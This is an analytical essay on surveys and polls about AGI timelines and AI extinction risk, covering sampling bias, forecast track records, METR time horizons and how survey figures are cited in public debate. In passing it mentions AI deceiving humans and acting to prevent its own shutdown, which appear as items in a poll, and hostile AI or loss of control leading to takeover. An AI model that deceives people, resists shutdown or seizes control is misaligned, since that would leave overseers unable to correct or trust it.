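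Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely as average to respond, perhaps because $50 matters less to senior and well-paid people. The shortage of such respondents probably has little effect on the results. If industry researchers make up 25 percent of non-respondents and 15 percent of respondents, and differ from academics by 20 points on some question, the overall result moves by less than 2 points. But this check covers only public traits. Two professors with similar careers may differ in how seriously they take AGI, and that may be why only one of them opens the email.

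Grace can say more about people who started the survey but didn't finish. About 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end, and about 95 percent of those answered the final question, on extinction. She assumes the worst case, that everyone missing was among the least worried. If the 5 least worried people out of 100 leave, the middle of the original 100 falls at roughly the 47th percentile of the 95 who remain, or at about the 45th if another 5 percent skip the question. The answer at both percentiles is still 5 percent, so drop-outs can't have produced the survey's best-known number.

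The same reasoning does not protect the median from bias caused by the 85 percent who never replied. If all of them were less worried than the least worried respondent, the true median would be lower than any answer in the data. Nobody thinks that is the case, but a much smaller difference would be enough to change the headline result. In the survey, 58 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. The median for everyone contacted would fall below 5 percent if that share were about ten points lower among non-respondents, or just under 48.6 percent (0.15 × 58 + 0.85 × 48.6 ≈ 50).

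Such a gap is possible, though it might only lower the median to 3 or 4 percent. Grace gives two good arguments that the gap is small. Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. And only 15 percent of the people who opened the survey left without answering, many of them probably before they reached the page that first mentions extinction. But both arguments concern people who opened the survey, and most of those she contacted did not. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect. Offering $500 to a few hundred randomly chosen non-respondents would test for the gap fairly directly, since most of the people who then answered would be ones the ordinary survey misses.

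### Whether to ask for predictions

O'Donovan and colleagues doubt that researchers have special knowledge of the future, and they argue that surveys asking for predictions "mask the uncertainty and diversity" normal in science. These objections are more fundamental than concerns about sampling because they are about the question itself, and would apply even if everyone invited had responded.

The objection applies more to the headlines than to the data. A single year such as 2047 hides disagreement, but Grace and colleagues also plot hundreds of individual forecasts. Probabilities can also show one person's uncertainty. Asked how good or bad HLMI would be, 64 percent of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Someone with such divided views could choose only one answer to UCL's statement that AGI is inevitable.

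The UCL team is more convincing when it says that a forecasting question fixes the subject in advance. A respondent who thinks the main danger is the power of a few companies can enter a probability of extinction, but can't express that view through the number. The AI Impacts survey partly makes up for this by listing eleven worrying scenarios and letting respondents add their own, though only 115 of about 1,345 did.

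Neither side claims that the forecasts are reliable. Grace calls them rough estimates but defends them, arguing that people have to act on some guess about the future. She and her colleagues point out that the answers differ so much that few can be close to the truth, and that small changes in a question shift even the average. Averaging many guesses helps when some people guess too high and others too low, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. The only way to check for such a mistake is to compare old forecasts with what happened.

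### Mathematics came early

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to write a good high-school history essay by 2026. Chatbots could do so by early 2023.

The largest forecasting error so far is in mathematics. In October 2023, respondents gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing open problem within 27 years, by 2050. The question's examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem.

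According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

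On a strict reading, the Riemann proof arguably doesn't meet the survey's description, which requires AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search from a simpler setting and Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Even so, 2050 would now be hard to defend as the date by which AI has an even chance of meeting that description.

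In 2025, LEAP asked an easier question, about the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert said 60 percent by 2040. The Riemann proof meets that description, so the experts were right to think it more likely than not. They were much less accurate about timing, because if that 60 percent is spread at a constant rate over the roughly fifteen years to 2040, the chance by November 2026 is only about 7 percent.

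Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by the end of 2025, and experts 8.6 percent.

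| Event | Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes a good high-school history essay | 2016 | Even odds by 2026 | By early 2023 |
| AI wins Olympiad gold | 2022 | 2030 (experts), 2035 (superforecasters) | July 2025 |
| AI solves a long-standing open problem without further human input | October 2023 | Even odds by 2050 | Two Millennium problems solved with AI in 2026, at least one with human guidance |
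| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium problem | 2025 | 60% by 2040 | 2026 |

Three of these four rows are about mathematics, and they probably share a cause, since AI's mathematical reasoning improved much faster than people expected. They are therefore closer to one large mistake than to three separate ones. They also don't show that researchers are always too cautious. Fifteen of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 editions, so researchers seem to have concluded that their predecessors were too hopeful about most of them. That is weaker evidence than an actual outcome, because the survey kept every old task whether or not AI could already do it.

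### A year of forecasts

A more systematic check comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Around the turn of 2025, it asked 421 people to forecast AI progress to the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the median forecasts with the results. Five of the questions concerned scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
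|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best score stood at 66.3 percent. That score was later corrected to 72.6 percent, which makes the forecast nearly 13 points too low.

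Forecasts about the wider world were worse. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but they had $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters a partly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth to the correct figure would still have given only about $22 billion. Forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

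Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigned to its models. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three levels. One way to score these forecasts is to average the squared differences between each probability and 1, the value for an event that happened. The result is 0.26, where 0 is perfect and answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. The forecasts therefore showed no skill, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters.

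AI Digest recruited these respondents, who were not typical researchers, mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. In the AI Impacts survey, which used almost the same definition about a year earlier, the 50 percent date was 2047. News during that year may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from the kind of people who read an AI forecasting newsletter. Because the field's surveys don't represent this group, its good record on benchmarks isn't evidence that the thousands of authors AI Impacts contacted forecast accurately.

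### The time-horizon test

In spring 2026, LEAP asked its panel about a test run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then sees which of those tasks an AI system can complete. The system's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete four times out of five. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it.

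When the survey opened on 20 April, the best 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research asked how long it would be by the end of 2026, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and only 18 minutes below the experts'.

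The experts' forecast looks much too low, though the final result won't be known until after the end of December. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and roughly every four months more recently. Starting from 3.1 hours in early May, the horizon would reach about 7 hours by the end of the year at the slower rate and about 12 hours at the faster one.

The panel's longer forecast is even more cautious. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December 2026 means a doubling about every seven months, which matches the older trend. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours would then take three or four years, or more than two years per doubling. Together, these forecasts imply a sharp slowdown beginning in 2027, though they are medians of separate answers, so perhaps no single expert expected exactly this.

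Whether a forecast counts as a near miss also depends on the measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the test and found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions, but the horizons do. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If that adjustment applied equally to the 80 percent figure, the Mythos reading would be between 4 and 4.6 hours, and every group's median would already have been too low in May. METR also added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, so the final score may depend on which version of the test the institute uses.

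The same multiple can also be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that for AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take them 30. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. LEAP's forecasts are above this range, where each doubling adds roughly the same difficulty. But some of the rapid early growth that forecasters extrapolate came from AI moving through the range where difficulty barely rises.

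Even a forecaster with a good record can underestimate AI progress. Ajeya Cotra ranked third of the 421 respondents in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she forecast that METR's 50 percent horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after a new model scored about 12 hours, she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The uncertainty on that score ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the score alone didn't prove her forecast wrong. She changed her mind because half the growth she had expected for the year seemed to have happened by early March.

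### What a good record leaves open

The AI Digest median for RE-Bench was almost exactly right, but some of the reasoning behind it was poor. Some forecasters gave scores above 1.82, the highest possible average implied by the survey's notes, and apparently hadn't considered the limit. Some of those who forecast below 0.9 called their answers naive guesses. The median was accurate partly because errors on either side cancelled out. Its accuracy also depended on which systems people had tested, since the result of 1.13 comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and a rival model might have scored higher.

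Forecasters who overestimated SWE-Bench scores argued that companies were training their models for that kind of test and that scores tend to climb quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that the scores didn't go higher. A forecaster who abandoned sound arguments because of one miss might do worse the next year.

A bigger difficulty for AGI dates is that accuracy on short-term forecasts may not carry over to long-term ones. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than people who expected it later, but the two groups turned out about equally accurate, so a year of results gave no reason to trust one group's date over the other's. Their main disagreement may not have been about benchmarks. Two people can expect identical scores next year and still put AGI decades apart if one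 thinks high scores mean that AI can nearly do people's jobs and the other thinks AI with those scores would still be far from doing them.

Some evidence supports the second view. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and results a computer can check, and that its test leaves out the advantage of a worker who knows the project. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on tasks from Epoch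 AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

These results are weaker evidence for late AGI dates than they may seem. Models are also getting better at such work, and the standard one group sets for its staff is hard to meet. The AI Digest forecasters also underestimated revenue, which depends on customers finding AI useful, by far more than they underestimated any benchmark score. A forecaster who had assumed that high scores would bring in little money would have been even less accurate.

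## How survey answers are used as evidence in public debate

People usually cite AGI surveys to support a further conclusion. Four such arguments are common, and each needs more than the survey's numbers.

| Conclusion drawn from the survey | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| Some experts hold this view | The respondents are experts and meant what they answered |
| The view is probably correct | Most experts hold it, and their agreement is a good guide to the truth |
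| A government or a person should act on the number | The number is accurate enough for the decision |
| The government has a public mandate for a policy | The public was asked about that policy and holds a settled view on it |

### Showing that a view exists

Katja Grace makes the least demanding of these arguments in the AI Impacts FAQ. She argues that the survey disproves something people have often assumed or said, that nobody who works in AI worries about it destroying humanity. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured, so she sees the survey as a case for investigating the danger seriously. The blog Slate Star Codex used the 2016 edition in the same way, against the claim that no serious AI researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050. A few dozen respondents had been certain that it would arrive by then.

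This argument holds even if the respondents are atypical or wrong, and even in the worst case of non-response bias. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 38 percent of 2,704 respondents, or about 1,030 people, gave at least a 10 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes. If everyone who didn't reply would have answered zero, those 1,030 would still be about 5 percent of all the researchers contacted.

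The weakest premise is that a numerical estimate expresses a worry, since many respondents seem to have worked out their estimates while answering. But a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguistics researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite, asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement instead of asking for a number. In that survey, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The claim that nobody in the field is worried is therefore very hard to defend. Grace and colleagues' stronger claim, that the concern is "widely held within the AI research community", does depend on who replied.

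### The dispute over the extinction figures

The AI Impacts survey has four questions about extinction. In one, every respondent assumes HLMI will exist and divides 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also answers one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, which cover both extinction and a similarly permanent loss of human power.

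| Question, 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

In January 2024, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* then collected objections from researchers and a journalist who studies the AI safety movement.

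Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined an invitation after reading the questions. He complained of an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and objected that respondents had to assume, for some questions, that HLMI would be built. He is right that this affects the answers. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 60 percent chance of ever existing, and a 5 percent chance of ending extremely badly if it does, gives that outcome only a 3 percent chance overall. But the three direct questions don't include the assumption, and their median answers are no lower.

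Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that this drew attention away from more urgent problems. One version of the question names loss of control as the cause, and its median answer is twice as high. Leaving out the cause may therefore have lowered the estimates.

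Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. They were, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the estimates for extremely bad outcomes. Her point about the venues is harder to answer because nobody has asked researchers who publish at the ethics conferences the same questions.

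Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI risk. In the FAQ, Grace replies that funding has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please any one funder. The team also spends much of the money on paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. This reasonably answers the suspicion that the team slanted the results, but an honest team can still choose questions that interest its own community. Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should ask about existential risk, without excluding other concerns.

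Dietterich's remaining objection is that most respondents probably don't analyze the risk carefully, and that nobody asks them to justify their numbers. Grace largely accepts this, and says it would often be better to respond to the forecasts with more dedicated analysis than to act on the exact figures. She also concedes that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary, because respondents may have been thinking of a permanent loss of human power or of other disasters.

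The article's headline makes a stronger claim than its critics do. Showing that the survey exaggerates the risk would require a better estimate, and none of the critics offers one. But some evidence suggests that the 5 percent figure is unstable. A 2019 survey of researchers from two of the same venues used the same five outcomes, and its median for "extremely bad" was 2 percent.

An earlier claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent risk of extinction came from the 2022 edition. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, objected that only 4 percent of those contacted had answered the question. Most of the others never saw it, because they had not taken the survey or had been randomly assigned a different version. The better objection is that the claim matches only the loss-of-control version, which 162 people answered, while the other medians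 that year were 5 percent.

### When agreement among experts is evidence

People also use surveys to argue that a view is probably correct because most experts hold it. This reasoning is often sensible, and it is how most people know that smoking causes lung cancer. It works best when the experts reached their views independently, know about the matter in question, and would have found out if they were wrong.

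Independence matters more than the number of people. Suppose that any two respondents' errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If individual errors are equally large on average, the mean of n estimates is as precise as the mean of this many independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the errors in respondents' forecasts have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, averaging 2,778 forecasts is about as accurate as averaging 5 independent ones. Nobody knows the real correlation for AGI forecasts, but researchers read the same papers, use the same products and hear the same predictions from company heads, so their errors are probably not independent.

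AI researchers are also self-selected. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out that a belief in AI's power to change the world is one of the main reasons people enter the field, and that colleagues then reinforce that belief. They think this inflates estimates of extinction risk, because someone who believes a technology is extremely powerful can reasonably expect it to do great harm.

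Expertise in AI covers only part of most AGI questions. A researcher may know why a training method fails but have no special knowledge of how governments would respond to mass unemployment or whether a hostile AI could take over a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor trust trained forecasters more than AI experts, citing research in other fields. However, the AI experts in the 2022 tournament were less wrong than the superforecasters in their forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad.

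The clearest difference between the consensus on smoking and a consensus on AGI is feedback. Medical researchers compared smokers with non-smokers in many countries over decades, and a mistaken theory would have failed to match the death records. People can come to trust forecasts in the same way, since meteorologists, for example, learn every morning whether yesterday's forecast was right. AI researchers have had some feedback on their forecasts of near-term progress, which has revealed large errors, especially about mathematics, but they have had none on their forecasts of what happens after AGI arrives.

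Often there is no consensus to defer to. A median of 5 percent doesn't mean that most respondents think the risk is 5 percent, and in the UCL survey only 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable. AAAI's 76 percent is closer to a consensus, but respondents could interpret the question in very different ways.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

In 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, used a survey to argue that experts did not share the fears in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The book cited surveys by Müller and Bostrom, and Etzioni doubted that their respondents were typical. Walsh (2017) explains in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and that people at such a conference are likely to expect AGI early.

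Etzioni had AAAI send one question to 193 of its fellows, whom it honors for sustained contributions to AI. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, from science to dealing with other people, and then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the wording. Eighty fellows replied, including Geoffrey Hinton and Peter Norvig.

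| Option | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that 92.5 percent of the fellows thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". MIT Technology Review published his article under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He also quoted fellows' comments. According to BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, one fellow expected superintelligence to take centuries, "but not never", and another called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump.

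The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, listed Dafoe as a research associate, but the magazine's description of him doesn't mention this. Their main point was that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Bostrom thought respondents to the surveys he cited gave too little probability to late dates. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change if most of the damage is more than 25 years away.

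Dafoe and Russell added that in Müller and Bostrom's survey, more than half of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or worse. But only 29 people on that list had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people.

They also argued that the two surveys' results on timing were consistent. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a date more than 25 years away for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI, so most would naturally put superintelligence more than 25 years away too. To show how easily the numbers could be used to support the opposite story, they suggested the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That headline would also be an overstatement, because people can expect something without thinking it inevitable.

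Dafoe and Russell were right about the main issue. Etzioni's conclusion depends on his own premise that nothing more than 25 years away is a threat, and the poll didn't ask the fellows whether they accepted it. Their claim that the surveys agree is weaker. "More than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 2900, so the poll results would have looked the same even if the fellows had been far more sceptical than Müller and Bostrom's respondents. Walsh calls the question ambiguous and the options too coarse to support many conclusions.

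Etzioni apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump. He welcomed what he saw as agreement that claims about AI risk should rest on data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he did not withdraw his interpretation.

Later evidence supported his suspicion about the earlier sample. In early 2017, Walsh repeated Müller and Bostrom's question about when machines will be able to do most human professions. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among 200 authors from two general AI conferences and 2065 among 101 robotics experts, compared with 2040 in the earlier survey. Walsh's respondents chose from a list of dates, which may explain some of the gap. Readers of a news website, most of them presumably not AI experts, gave a median of 2039.

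Walsh concluded that the public might have more time to prepare than it feared. After the progress of 2026, the dates given by the experts he surveyed look more likely to be too late than too early. Surveying a more representative sample of experts can measure expert opinion more accurately and still produce a worse forecast.

### Acting on a survey's number

Narayanan and Kapoor reject using extinction probabilities in public policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to AI causing human extinction. Another is to calculate it from a trusted model. This works reasonably well for asteroids, since physics connects their size to the damage they cause, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. The third is personal judgement,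 which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

They add that a good track record can't settle who is right, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never reports less than 1 percent. If the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster scored better.

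Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters face different events and luck affects each score separately. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. Nobody has a record that long either, so the practical conclusion holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor's last objection is about legitimacy. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, for example by banning the release of open AI models, and that researchers' guess of 5 percent doesn't provide one. They conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply present researchers' combined numbers. They don't object to private decision-makers using forecasts, or to forecasts of nearer and better-defined milestones.

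Grace replies that every policy depends on a guess about the future. A government that hurries a technology along, or leaves it alone, is also guessing about its benefits and harms. When there is no trustworthy model, she would often prefer the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that if the risk is so uncertain, they can't be confident that restricting AI development would "increase x-risk", as they claim is likely.

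Whether an unreliable number matters depends on the decision. If a policy costs C, removes a fraction r of the risk, and the disaster would cost L, it is worth adopting when the probability p satisfies:

p × r × L > C

Suppose the disaster would cost 10,000 units. A testing rule that costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1 percent. The median superforecaster, the median expert in the tournament (3 percent) and the median AI Impacts respondent all gave different estimates above that threshold. A ban that costs 300 units and removes half the risk is worthwhile only if the risk is above 6 percent. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey was 5 percent with one wording of the question and 10 percent with another, so whether the ban appears worthwhile depends on which wording is used.

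Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, that is, policies with a very low threshold. The commenter reasonably asked whether those policies would also be good enough if the risk turned out to be high.

The same test works for career decisions. A 22-year-old who starts medical training in 2026 and plans to retire at 67 would stop working in 2071. The AI Impacts survey's even-odds dates are 2047 for machines being able to do every task and 2116 for every occupation. The first date suggests that machines could do the job by the middle of that career, and the second that they couldn't until long after it. This gives the student a reason to prefer skills that would be useful in either case, though it doesn't settle the decision.

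### Public polls as a mandate

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against what it sees as reckless AI development, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute released a poll at the same time. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) says the results signal "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders" to advance cautiously.

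Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the firm's online survey of 2,000 American adults. Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description listed abilities such as outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI. Respondents then read that many AI researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could happen rapidly, "potentially within months or even weeks". The description ended with the "enormous benefits" that supporters expect and the "extreme risks" that critics warn of.

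| How superhuman AI should be developed | Share |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Answers classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | About 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |

The institute adds the first two rows and reports that 64 percent think superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. Combining the rows is fair and fits the statement's conditional ban quite well. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the two shares separately, which is even better, because someone who wants proof of safety may be eager for the technology once the proof exists. Transformer also discloses that the institute funds its publisher.

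Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, went much further, saying in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure appears to include everyone except the 5 percent who chose "as quickly as possible", even people who gave an ambiguous answer or none and people who prefer normal business processes, which is arguably how companies develop AI now.

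The description may also have influenced the answers. The sentence about weeks or months makes superhuman AI sound hard to stop once expert-level AI exists, and the description did not mention that other researchers doubt this. But few respondents accepted that the step would be quick, so the sentence may have had little influence. Respondents also rated lists of benefits and risks, including human extinction. If they did this before giving their overall position, as the order of the published results suggests, both lists would have been fresh in their minds.

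Bryson Gillette also reports that people who know more about AI see stronger reasons for caution. Among those with high knowledge scores, 79 percent thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of those with low scores. This finding is partly circular, because people raised their scores by saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, and anyone who believes that has more reason to be afraid. However, people who described themselves as advanced or expert users were more open to unrestricted development.

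Some respondents agreed with policies that contradict each other. Among people who work in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development and even more supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 4 percent of these workers must have supported both.

Earlier polls show how much the answer options matter. AI Impacts collected American polls from 2023 on pausing AI development, in which support ranged from 49 to 80 percent. In two of these polls, both by YouGov, support for a six-month pause was 56 percent and 80 percent. The four published answers add up to 76 percent in the first poll and 99 percent in the second, which suggests that only the first let people say they were unsure. Among people who took a side, support was closer, at 74 percent and 81 percent.

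News reports can also change the policy that respondents are said to support. In September 2023, YouGov asked 1,118 voters about superintelligence for the AI Policy Institute, which advocates oversight of AI to prevent catastrophes (AI Policy Institute, *Poll shows voters oppose open sourcing AI models*). PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes a question on whether regulation should have "the goal of delaying super intelligence". Sixty-three percent said yes, 16 percent said no and 21 percent didn't know. But the headline says the 63 percent want to prevent superintelligence "from ever being achieved". A voter who wants ten more years to prepare would support a delay and oppose a permanent ban.

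Polls by organisations that don't campaign on AI also find a cautious public, so campaign groups didn't invent that caution. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) adds that eight in ten want the government to make human control of AI a priority. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards. But according to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it.

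A politician could cite these polls as good evidence of public support for safety standards. They are much weaker evidence of support for a ban, because a ban would have drawbacks that the questions hardly mention. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, 59 percent thought competition with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. A pollster could test how firm support for a ban is by asking a random half of respondents whether they would still want one if China refused to join, or if the ban delayed new medicines by ten years.

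### One result in three citations

The median answer to the most general question about extinction in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 5 percent. A newspaper might report this result in three ways.

| Citation | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "In a 2023 survey answered by about 15 percent of the AI authors contacted, at least half of those asked gave a 5 percent chance or more that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power." | Accurate |
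| "AI experts say there is a 5 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity." | Overstated |
| "At least half of the AI researchers surveyed see a 5 percent chance or more of AI causing extinction or something similar, because they know how little control they have over their own systems." | Invents a reason |

The overstated version presents widely scattered guesses as one shared estimate. It also leaves out the loss of human power, so it describes a narrower event than the one respondents judged. And it doesn't mention that most of the people contacted never replied.

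The number in the last version of the sentence matches the published paper, but nobody asked these respondents for their reasons. Some may have been thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, or of a government that uses it to rule permanently, and in both cases the AI could be doing exactly what its users want. Answers to the loss-of-control version of the question don't show these respondents' reasons either, because different people answered it and its wording specified the cause. An editor could fix the sentence by cutting everything from "because" onwards.
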